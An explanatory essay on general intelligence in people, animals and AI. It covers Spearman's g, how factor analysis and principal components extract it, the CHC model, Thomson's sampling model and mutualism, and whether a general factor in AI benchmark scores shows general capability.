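# General intelligence in animals, children and machines, and whether one number can measure it

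## What people mean by general intelligence

General intelligence is whatever allows a person, an animal or a machine to do well at many kinds of mental task. Psychologists use it to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Biologists ask whether a crow or a chimpanzee has it or has only a set of separate skills, and AI researchers argue over whether their programs have it yet. The phrase has several meanings in these discussions, and people often switch between them in the middle of an argument.

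The scientific use of the term dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed a single general factor to explain this. A year later, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first standardized intelligence test, as *High-performing teams*, a paper on group intelligence, recounts. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) traces a separate history in AI, from an early program called the general problem solver, through John McCarthy's call for "generality in AI", to the present goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists, who already had a definition.

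### Correlations, populations, constructs and metrics

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose a hundred people take a vocabulary test and a jigsaw test. If those who beat the average on one usually beat it on the other, the correlation is positive. At 1 the two sets of scores line up perfectly; at 0 they show no such tendency in either direction. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average on each test, divide by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), multiply the person's two results together, and average the products:

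r = (1/n) Σ z₁z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are one person's rescaled scores on the two tests, and n is the number of people.

Correlations describe a population, meaning the whole group that a study is about, so they can change when the group does. In *The g Factor*, a book-length defence of a single general ability, Jensen (1998) gives the example of students at selective universities. Admission depends on grades and test scores, so these students are more alike in general ability than people at large, which makes the general factor look smaller among them.

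A construct, such as anxiety or intelligence, is an attribute that researchers infer because they cannot observe it directly. The usual standard for accepting a construct is that many separate lines of evidence should converge on it and favour it over its rivals. *g versus c*, a review of individual and collective intelligence, takes this standard from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. A metric is a rule for turning observations into a number, and one construct can have several. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists three that researchers use for general intelligence: a weighted sum of scores from a varied set of tests, the total score on one test with varied questions, and the score on a narrower test that correlates strongly with the others.

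### Four senses of the phrase

For psychologists who study how people differ, general intelligence is a statistical factor. When they give a group of people a set of different tests, called a test battery, they usually find a positive manifold, in which every test correlates positively with every other. Statistical methods can then express much of that pattern through a single variable, called the g factor or g, on which each person ranks higher or lower. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, compare g to birth weight, which is a variable on which people differ, not a mechanism inside each person. Differences in birth weight may still cause differences in health, athletic ability and survival, and a statistician who couldn't weigh babies could infer birth weight from those later outcomes.

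In ordinary speech, intelligence means a mental capacity that explains a person's success in many areas. The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* and reprinted in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997. Gottfredson calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. She explicitly excludes mere book learning and test-taking skill.

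Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement. By the deadline, 100 had answered and 52 of them had signed. Only four of those who refused told her that they disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. This is decent evidence that the definition had wide support among researchers in the field, but the tally is a rough measure because Gottfredson chose whom to invite, and the invitees had to accept or refuse all 25 of the statement's conclusions together, including contentious ones about racial groups.

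The statement also asserts that intelligence tests of every type measure this same intelligence, and a few years later Gottfredson (1998), in *The General Intelligence Factor*, wrote that most experts use g as their working definition. This treats the capacity and the factor as the same thing, which needs an argument. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain why using the claim that Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. This seems to describe a cause within Einstein, but a factor model supports a different claim, that another person with a lower position on the factor would have scored lower. For height the two claims are equivalent, since Einstein could reach the top shelf by wearing platform shoes, just as a taller man could without them. Borsboom and colleagues argue that someone would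 first have to show the same equivalence for intelligence.

One way to look for a general capacity within a person is to test the same people repeatedly. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults perform nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months, and asked whether a person's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. Daily ups and downs differ from lasting changes in ability, so a stable general capacity could still exist. But the result does mean that correlations across many people can't be used to infer how one person's mind is organized.

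Biologists also mean a capacity, but they cannot ask animals to define words, so they look for flexible behaviour in new situations. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the usual definition, in which an intelligent animal picks up knowledge from its physical or social surroundings, uses it to act effectively in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and solves new problems. The digging wasp does not meet this definition. It measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside, which looks purposeful, but if anything interrupts it, it goes back to the first step.

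Psychologists once described human intelligence in similar terms. William Stern, an early theorist of intelligence, called it "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life" (quoted in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*). But researchers agree less than the similar wording suggests. Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility*, found that biologists use "flexibility" for anything from behaviour not wholly fixed by instinct to a species' talent for inventing new ways to find food. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) surveyed work on animals from macaques to flies and report in *NSF Workshop Report* that intelligence still has no single agreed definition.

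In AI the phrase often means breadth of competence, or how many kinds of task a system can do, regardless of why it can do them. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, summarizes their standard as breadth together with depth, without requiring perfection or universality. The question of whether "general" should mean universal also underlies a public dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored, does not entail general intelligence. The strength of this objection depends on which sense of the phrase is meant. Wide benchmark success is direct evidence of breadth, as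 far as the benchmarks cover the range of tasks that matter, but weaker evidence of how a system would cope with something its training had not prepared it for.

That last concern is about general intelligence in the sense of efficiency at learning new tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. It follows the AI researcher François Chollet in emphasising how efficiently a system gains skills more than how many it already has. Jensen gives an example that illustrates the difference. After months of daily practice, some people could repeat 70 or more random digits after one hearing, where the average adult manages about seven, but their span for random letters was still about seven.

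### Clones and narrow machines

A g factor can be extracted from test scores only if people's scores differ. A thousand clones of one very versatile person, with identical brains, upbringing and knowledge, could all cook, argue a legal case, repair a pump and learn Finnish in a year. They would be generally intelligent by the standards of capacity, breadth and learning efficiency. But if they took ten tests, every clone would get the same score on each test. The standard deviation would be zero, and calculating a correlation would mean dividing by zero. No g factor could be extracted, so the clones could not be said to have a low g.

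Now suppose some of the clones slept badly, and poor sleep lowers every score a little. If little else varies, the scores will have a strong general factor that measures how well each clone slept, because correlations don't depend on the absolute size of differences.

None of this need embarrass defenders of g. Jensen, in a passage that Borsboom and Dolan quote, wrote that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1", that is, by studying one person, whereas intelligence in the sense of mental processes could be. *What General Intelligence Requires* also speaks of a sample of one, but it means humanity, which it treats as the only available instance of general intelligence. The two remarks are compatible because only Jensen's is about a factor.

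The opposite case is a population of narrow machines. A factory builds devices, and each device can sort coins, read barcodes, weigh parcels and count bottles. Each job has its own mechanism, and the mechanisms share no components. The factory uses only good parts in some devices and only cheap parts in others. A device with good parts will tend to do all four jobs well.

If each score is the quality of the parts plus an independent quirk of the mechanism, and the variance of quality is four times that of each quirk, then every pair of jobs correlates at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For k tests that all correlate at r, the best single weighted sum accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance, which is 85% for the four jobs here. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human test batteries. So the devices have a stronger general factor than people do, even though none of them could learn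 a new job such as sorting buttons.

Real machines behave in a similar way. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi analysed ten attributes of different car models. The leading factor correlated positively with every attribute except gas mileage, including engine size and price, and amounted to whether a car was bigger or smaller than average.

None of this proves that human g resembles car size or the quality of parts. The factory devices do have a real common cause, and Jensen defended g with a similar example, in which two electric motors with no parts in common run off one battery and slow down together as it drains. But the devices can't handle new problems. Anyone who infers a versatile mind from a strong factor therefore needs further evidence about what the common cause does.

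Something can also have breadth without learning efficiency, or the reverse. A newborn baby can do almost nothing but will learn an enormous amount, while a machine with a fixed program for each of a million tasks would have great breadth and learn nothing. Breadth doesn't require a general capacity either, since an animal could in principle solve a wide range of problems with hundreds of inflexible specializations like the wasp's.

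### One thing or one number

Whether general intelligence is one thing is a separate question from whether one number can measure it. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, compare intelligence scores to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarizes share prices but doesn't cause economic growth. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, prefer the example of socioeconomic status, an index of income, education and social standing. A high income is part of what makes a person's socioeconomic status high, not a result of it. Kovacs and Conway deny that a single general ability lies behind IQ, but they still consider IQ useful for predicting how people will fare.

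A single thing can need more than one number to measure it. A heart is one organ, but a single score for its health would not distinguish a weak heartbeat from an irregular one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly split general intelligence into two metrics, one for the difficulty of the tasks an individual can do and one for how evenly the individual succeeds on tasks up to that difficulty.

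To show that general intelligence is one thing, researchers need to find out what happens inside a mind when it solves different kinds of problems. They need less evidence to show that a single number is useful. The number should predict performance on tasks outside the test, and the ranking it gives should not change much when the test uses different but equally varied tasks.

### Animals, children and machines

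Researchers who study animals compare either individuals of one species, looking for a g factor like the human one, or whole species, looking for a factor written as capital G. Finding one factor does not guarantee that the other exists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that animal studies usually have few subjects and a narrow range of tasks.

We can compare a child with other children of the same age, or with the same child a year earlier. IQ measures differences among children of the same age, so a child's IQ can stay at 100 from age six to sixteen while the child becomes far more capable. Measuring that growth requires a different scale, and IQ scores can't be used to determine whether all of a child's abilities grow together.

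Most recently, researchers have treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and extracted a general factor from the scores. But as Krakauer notes, developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, and they know many of the benchmarks in advance. The models are therefore more like the factory's devices than a random sample of adults. A general factor among them could come from shared mechanisms, shared training data, or later models being better at nearly everything.

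## The g factor and how it is extracted from test scores

Charles Spearman wanted to know whether the simple tests that psychologists of his day gave in laboratories had anything to do with intelligence in ordinary life. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire on how finely they could tell apart two musical pitches, two shades and two weights. Their teacher ranked them for cleverness, and two of the older children ranked their schoolmates for common sense outside school. At a preparatory school for well-off boys, Spearman compared the boys' ear for pitch with their examination results and with a ranking of their musical talent. The fullest set of correlations comes from 22 of these boys, all of whom took music lessons:

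| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and they form what Spearman called a hierarchy. With one exception, they never increase as you read down a column or from left to right along a row. Spearman was surprised that musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with pitch discrimination.

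Spearman knew that imprecise measurement pulls correlations towards zero, so he corrected for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, but his rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands.

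When Spearman applied the correction to the schoolchildren, he got a correlation of about 1 between general intelligence and a general power of sensory discrimination, and he concluded that the two coincide. This conclusion was too strong, because the estimates were imprecise with only 24 children at one school and 22 at the other. Two of the corrected values were 1.01 and 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation. Researchers at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' grades. Spearman reasonably objected that they had rushed each student through 22 tests in 45 minutes, while also recording details such as the shape of the student's nose. But Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, also describe the link between g and people's speed on very simple tasks as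 consistent but weak. The positive manifold and the idea of explaining it with one factor are the parts of Spearman's 1904 work that lasted.

### The one-factor model

Spearman supposed that every test draws on one common function plus something specific to that test. In modern notation, a person's rescaled score on test 1 is

z₁ = λ₁g + s₁

Here g is the person's position on the common factor, λ₁ is the test's loading (how strongly the test relates to the factor), and s₁ is everything specific to the test, including luck. The factor has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The specific parts do not correlate with g or with each other.

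To find the correlation between two tests, multiply each person's two scores together and average over everyone. This gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part and average to zero, and the fourth is λ₁λ₂g². Since g² averages 1, what remains is

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on g. This explains the hierarchy, because a test with a high loading correlates more strongly with every other test than a test with a low loading does.

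The model also makes a prediction that can fail. With four tests, r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₃r₂₄ both equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, so

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = 0

Psychologists call the left-hand side a tetrad difference. Checking the model this way requires at least four tests, because with three tests, the three loadings can almost always reproduce the three correlations exactly. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three possible products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close to equal. But with 22 boys, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the data could not have ruled out many other models.

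Spearman found a case where the prediction fails. Two Latin papers correlated with each other at 0.66 and two French papers at 0.71, but the Latin papers correlated with the French ones at an average of only 0.59. The tetrad difference is about 0.66 × 0.71 − 0.59², or 0.12. The two Latin papers, or the two French ones, must have shared something beyond the general factor. Spearman concluded that his law holds only for tests that are reasonably different from one another.

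### Components and factors

Researchers use two main methods to extract a general factor from a table of correlations, and the methods give different numbers. Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the weighted sum is then ¼ of the total of the entries in the correlation table, which are four 1s (each test with itself) and twelve 0.5s (each pair, counted in both directions). This gives 10/4 = 2.5, which is called the first eigenvalue. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of it. Each test correlates with the component at √0.625, or 0.79.

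Factor analysis fits Spearman's model instead. If all the loadings are equal and the product of any two is 0.5, each loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71. The factor then accounts for half the variance of each test, and so for 50% of the total.

The gap between 62.5% and 50% arises because a component is a sum of actual scores, which include the specific parts. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, of which 8 comes from the common factor and 2 from the specific parts. The sum therefore correlates with the factor at √0.8, or about 0.89, which makes it a good but imperfect estimate of g in Spearman's sense.

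The same steps for k tests that all correlate at r give a first eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r, and dividing by k gives the share, (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, as with the factory's devices. The share falls as tests are added, even if the correlations stay the same:

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 55% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 32% | 51% |

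A share of 50% could thus come from two uncorrelated tests or from 40 substantially correlated ones. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human batteries at 40–60%, which is informative only because those batteries are fairly large. In a battery of ten tests, that range corresponds to average correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56.

In a master's thesis from Edinburgh, *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, Major (2010) measured how much these choices matter. Major used the scores of 433 adults on 42 tests, drew many small batteries of those tests at random, and extracted a general factor from each battery by several methods. The factor's average share of the variance was 40% with factor analysis and 52% with PCA. PCA exaggerated loadings most for tests that were only weakly related to the general factor. In batteries of four tests plus the one under study, a test of immediate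 visual memory loaded at 0.44 with PCA and about 0.32 with factor analysis.

Major also compared first components from small batteries with a g based on a fuller model of the tests. The correlations averaged 0.81 for batteries of three tests, 0.89 for five and 0.93 for nine. The simple model predicts almost the same values. If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.4, the total score on k tests should correlate with the factor at √(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)), which gives 0.82, 0.88 and 0.93.

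The other tests in a battery also affect a test's loading. A puzzle in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks had loadings from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on which two other tests accompanied it. Major concludes that a first component from a small battery is too crude for research into what g is, although researchers often use one. Major cites a survey of work published from 1994 to 2006, in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first component as g.

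### The layers beneath g

Spearman's Latin and French papers were an early sign that one factor is not enough. Similar tests correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings on g predict, so later psychologists added factors for groups of similar tests. In 1993, John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and found that a three-layer arrangement described them well. His work and that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as spelling or picturing a rotated shape. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as short-term memory and processing speed, and g is usually at the top. Statisticians get g in this model by extracting the broad factors, letting them correlate, and then looking for a factor that accounts for those correlations.

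Cattell proposed the two best-known broad abilities, fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge, as when a person works out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired and the ability to use them, and vocabulary tests measure it well.

Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) explain in *More than "just 1 g"?* that whether fluid or crystallized intelligence is closer to g depends on whether we compare broad abilities or individual tests. Among the broad abilities, fluid intelligence has the highest loading on g, often so high that statisticians cannot tell the two apart. But among individual tests, those of crystallized intelligence tend to have the highest loadings. Kaufman et al. (2012) found both patterns in two large American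 test batteries.

A vocabulary test can load more heavily on g than a reasoning puzzle does, even if fluid intelligence loads more heavily on g than crystallized intelligence does. This is because a test's loading on g is the product of its loading on a broad ability and that ability's loading on g. If fluid intelligence loads on g at 0.98 and a pattern puzzle loads on fluid intelligence at 0.70, the puzzle's loading on g is 0.69. If crystallized intelligence loads on g at only 0.85 but a vocabulary test loads on it at 0.90, the vocabulary test's loading on g is 0.77. Sarraf and colleagues suggest that any one reasoning puzzle draws on only part of fluid intelligence, whereas a vocabulary test is a fair sample of everything a person has learned. Cattell's theory was that people build up knowledge by investing fluid intelligence in learning, but a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle, which Sarraf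 and colleagues cite, did not support it.

A g extracted from test scores in one step is weighted towards crystallized ability, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Major describes a study by Kvist and Gustafsson in which immigrants and non-immigrants seemed to differ in g, but the differences came from the tests of crystallized ability.

Horn, one of the three men the CHC model is named after, rejected its top layer and regarded general factors as hodgepodges of distinct abilities. Carroll accepted g but granted that the g found in any one data set depends partly on the tests used. Major prefers a rival model that divides abilities into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors, with no separate factor for fluid intelligence. Researchers seldom test the whole CHC model because its ten broad abilities need at least three tests each, or 30 in total. The average study covers four or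 five of these abilities.

### Other tests and other countries

In 2004, Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues tested whether g depends on the choice of tests. They compared the g factors from three batteries taken by the same people and found that they correlated almost perfectly. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the study in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Excluding one battery, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, all the correlations between the g factors were at least 0.95.

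With the Cattell test included, the lowest correlation was 0.77. That test consists of four very similar pattern puzzles, so its "general" factor probably includes skill at that kind of puzzle. The near-perfect correlations are also between factors in a statistical model, which removes measurement error. Actual scores from two short batteries would agree less well, as Major's results imply.

Even so, this is strong evidence that g hardly depends on which tests are used, as long as they are varied. It is weaker evidence that g is a single cause, since two broad share indexes that list different companies can also rise and fall almost together.

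The positive manifold also appears outside the rich Western countries where most psychologists work. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, gathered 97 samples with 52,340 people. In 71 samples, the first analysis produced a single factor. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which themselves yielded a single higher-order factor. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, much as in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive in a sample of 217 adults in Ecuador.

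### School and work

*Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?* (Kaufman et al.) extracted one general factor from ability tests and another from tests of reading, writing and mathematics, using two samples of 2,520 and 4,969 American children and teenagers. The two factors correlated at about 0.83 on average, so they are closely related but distinct. This figure is higher than a correlation between IQ scores and school grades would be, because the model removes measurement error and both sets of tests were given in similar conditions. Some of the overlap may also come from similar content, since achievement tests and crystallized ability tests can contain much the same questions.

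Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance have fallen. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), in *General mental ability in the world of work*, argued that it predicts performance better than any other ability or trait, and better than experience. In 1998 they had estimated the correlation at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. On the corrected estimate, workers whose ability is one standard deviation above the mean would on average perform 0.22 standard deviations above the mean. Ability would account for about 5% of the variation in performance, compared with 26% if the correlation were 0.51.

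Much of the dispute is about the corrections. One allows for unreliable measures of performance, as Spearman's did. Another allows for range restriction, the shrinking of correlations among people chosen for high scores, such as a firm's employees or students at a selective university. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, and put the figure for twentieth-century data at 0.31. Critics reply that employers have long selected people for cognitive ability, so leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low.

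Even a correlation of 0.22 is useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants. But g is no longer clearly the best single predictor of job performance. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, may do better.

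### No zero and no unit

A g score has no true zero. Statisticians set the group's average to 0 for convenience, so a score of 0 means average ability rather than no ability. IQ scales relabel the average as 100 and set the standard deviation to 15, but they still have no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

A g score is measured in standard deviations of whichever group took the tests, not in a fixed unit such as the metre or the second. If a person scores 15 points above the average in a group with a standard deviation of 10, the rescaled score is 1.5. The same answers would give a rescaled score of only 1 in a more varied group with the same average and a standard deviation of 15.

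Loadings can also change between groups. Some researchers think that g is weaker among abler people, an idea called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. So finding a g factor in two countries is not enough to compare their levels of g. Warne and Burningham make this point about the 31 nations they studied, in a passage reproduced on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2019). Such a comparison would first require measurement invariance, which means the test relates to the same ability in the same way in each group.

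## Whether g is a capacity in the mind or a by-product

Many psychologists take the g factor as evidence of a general capacity. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
2. A single factor accounts for much of this pattern.
3. The best explanation of the factor is one variable that causes people to differ on all the tests.
4. That variable is a capacity that each person has and uses to solve problems.

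Almost everyone accepts the correlations and agrees that one factor summarizes much of them, but researchers disagree about whether that factor reflects a single cause and, if so, whether that cause is a capacity within each person. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), g is usually interpreted as a single capacity within each person that causes the correlations. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) quotes the statistician David Bartholomew, who thought that positive correlations give some initial reason to believe in a common cause, but that another mechanism could have produced them.

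### Gould's and Shalizi's objections

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, which means mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He pointed out that a factor is only an axis drawn through a cloud of test scores. Other axes fit the scores equally well, such as those L. L. Thurstone used in the 1930s to describe people by several separate abilities.

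Changing the axes in a factor analysis does not make g vanish. If the axes follow clusters of similar tests, the resulting abilities usually correlate with one another, and a second analysis recovers g from those correlations, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Recovering g this way does not show that it is a cause.

Shalizi objects in *g, a Statistical Myth* that a general factor must appear whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. The variance of a weighted sum of standardized test scores is the total of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs of tests, where the w's are the weights and the r's are the correlations. If every r is positive, a mix of positive and negative weights gives a smaller total than the same weights all made positive. The first principal component uses the weights that maximize this variance, so its weights all have the same sign and every test correlates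 positively with it.

A large general factor is easy to get from positively correlated tests, though it is not mathematically guaranteed. Shalizi generated 1,000 random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. In one of these tables, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%. Psychologists who discard tests that correlate poorly with the rest will therefore make g look stronger.

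Shalizi suspects that tests correlate partly because psychologists accept new ones only if they correlate with the old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman's school examinations and pitch tests correlated even though nobody had chosen them this way. Physical tests also tend to correlate, yet few people would conclude that the body has a single organ of fitness. *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021) reproduces data on Michigan college students in which most pairs of physical tests correlate positively and none correlate negatively.

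Jensen answered the charge of reification by saying that scientists in every field infer things they can't observe, and judge them by how well they explain what can be observed. He also allowed, as van der Maas and colleagues note, that g might not correspond to any single process. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, cites Carroll for the view that it is unclear what is wrong with reification. These are fair replies to the claim that g cannot be real, but they don't show that it is. The general factor in AI benchmark scores raises the same question of whether it is real.

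### Thomson's sampling model

From 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that many small, independent causes could produce Spearman's results. He called these causes bonds and left open what they were. They might be genes, habits of thought or pieces of information.

Suppose the mind contains N elements. People differ in the strength of each element, with a variance of 1, and the strengths of different elements do not correlate. Test 1 draws at random on a fraction p₁ of the elements and test 2 on a fraction p₂, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths that the test draws on. The two scores then have variances of p₁N and p₂N. On average the tests share p₁p₂N elements, which is also their covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

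r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 elements and both fractions at one half, each test uses 500 elements and shares about 250 of them with the other. The correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Any number of such tests will correlate with one another at 0.5, the same correlations that a single factor produces if every test has a loading of 0.71. Spearman's tetrad differences are also zero, because the two products in each difference both equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄).

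Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor is enough. The factor's average share over 1,000 repeats was 29%. Raymond Cattell, a pupil of Spearman's, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he first saw Thomson's argument.

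Van der Maas and colleagues summarize several objections to the model from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to need much the same elements, but the two tests correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Shalizi concedes that the model also fits one factor too well, since real test batteries need several.

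Tredoux objects that Thomson only divided general ability into small parts, since any element that could contribute to any test is already a bit of general ability. He adds that if it is a mistake to treat an abstraction as a real thing, Thomson made that mistake many times over. Tredoux also argues that solving a hard problem requires taking steps in the right order, not just using more elements.

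The algebra partly supports Tredoux. The sum of a person's strengths across all N elements correlates with test 1 at p₁N/√(p₁N × N), or √p₁, which is exactly the test's loading on g. So g exists in Thomson's model in roughly the way that a person's wealth exists. It is a real total, but it needn't come from one source, and two people with the same total may be strong in quite different elements.

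In a comment on dynomight's essay, a reader called tailcalled compares g to temperature instead. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and the warmth has the same effects whatever its source. Similarly, many genes and experiences could affect g, which would then affect every ability. Experiments could in principle distinguish this model from Thomson's, because anything that raises a temperature-like g would improve performance on every test, while strengthening one of Thomson's elements would help only with the tests that use it.

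Correlations alone cannot settle whether g is a capacity in the mind or a by-product. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, which they took from ecology. The parts of a lake can support one another, so if lakes with clear water also tend to have more species and healthier plants, a biologist need not explain this by some general lake energy. Likewise, a child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make the memory more efficient.

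The model describes how each ability xᵢ grows over time:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the speed at which ability i grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from the other abilities. Kᵢ depends on resources such as the size of the relevant brain system. The first term makes the ability grow slowly at first, then faster, and then level off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The values of K differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone.

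Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, the limits average 3, and every M is 0.05. Someone whose limits were all exactly 3 would reach 3/(1 − 15 × 0.05), or 12, on every ability.

The limits in this simulation are uncorrelated, but the adult abilities correlate at about 0.5, even though the links between them are weak. Two abilities on their own would correlate at only 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.10. With 16 abilities, a high limit on the first also raises the other 14, which in turn raise the second. If M were above 1/15, the abilities would grow forever, a result that the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

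Unequal links between abilities can produce the layers beneath g. When van der Maas and colleagues set the strength of the links, M, to 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between the groups, they found four correlated factors with a general factor above them. They also found that a test can have a high loading on g either because the ability it measures helps many others or because many others help that ability. So a high loading does not mean that a test comes close to measuring the source of g.

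The model allows many values of M, so it is hard to refute. Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to falsify it would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Nobody has found one. Brain size, for example, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, according to a figure Tredoux cites. Some researchers have proposed that g depends on mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* (2020) replies that a network of interacting parts can explain g without any single basis. The failure to find a single basis is only weak evidence for mutualism, since a general capacity could itself depend on many parts of the brain. Studies that follow children over time test mutualism more directly, and some have found that vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow, as *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform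 Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) reports.

### Overlapping processes and networks of knowledge

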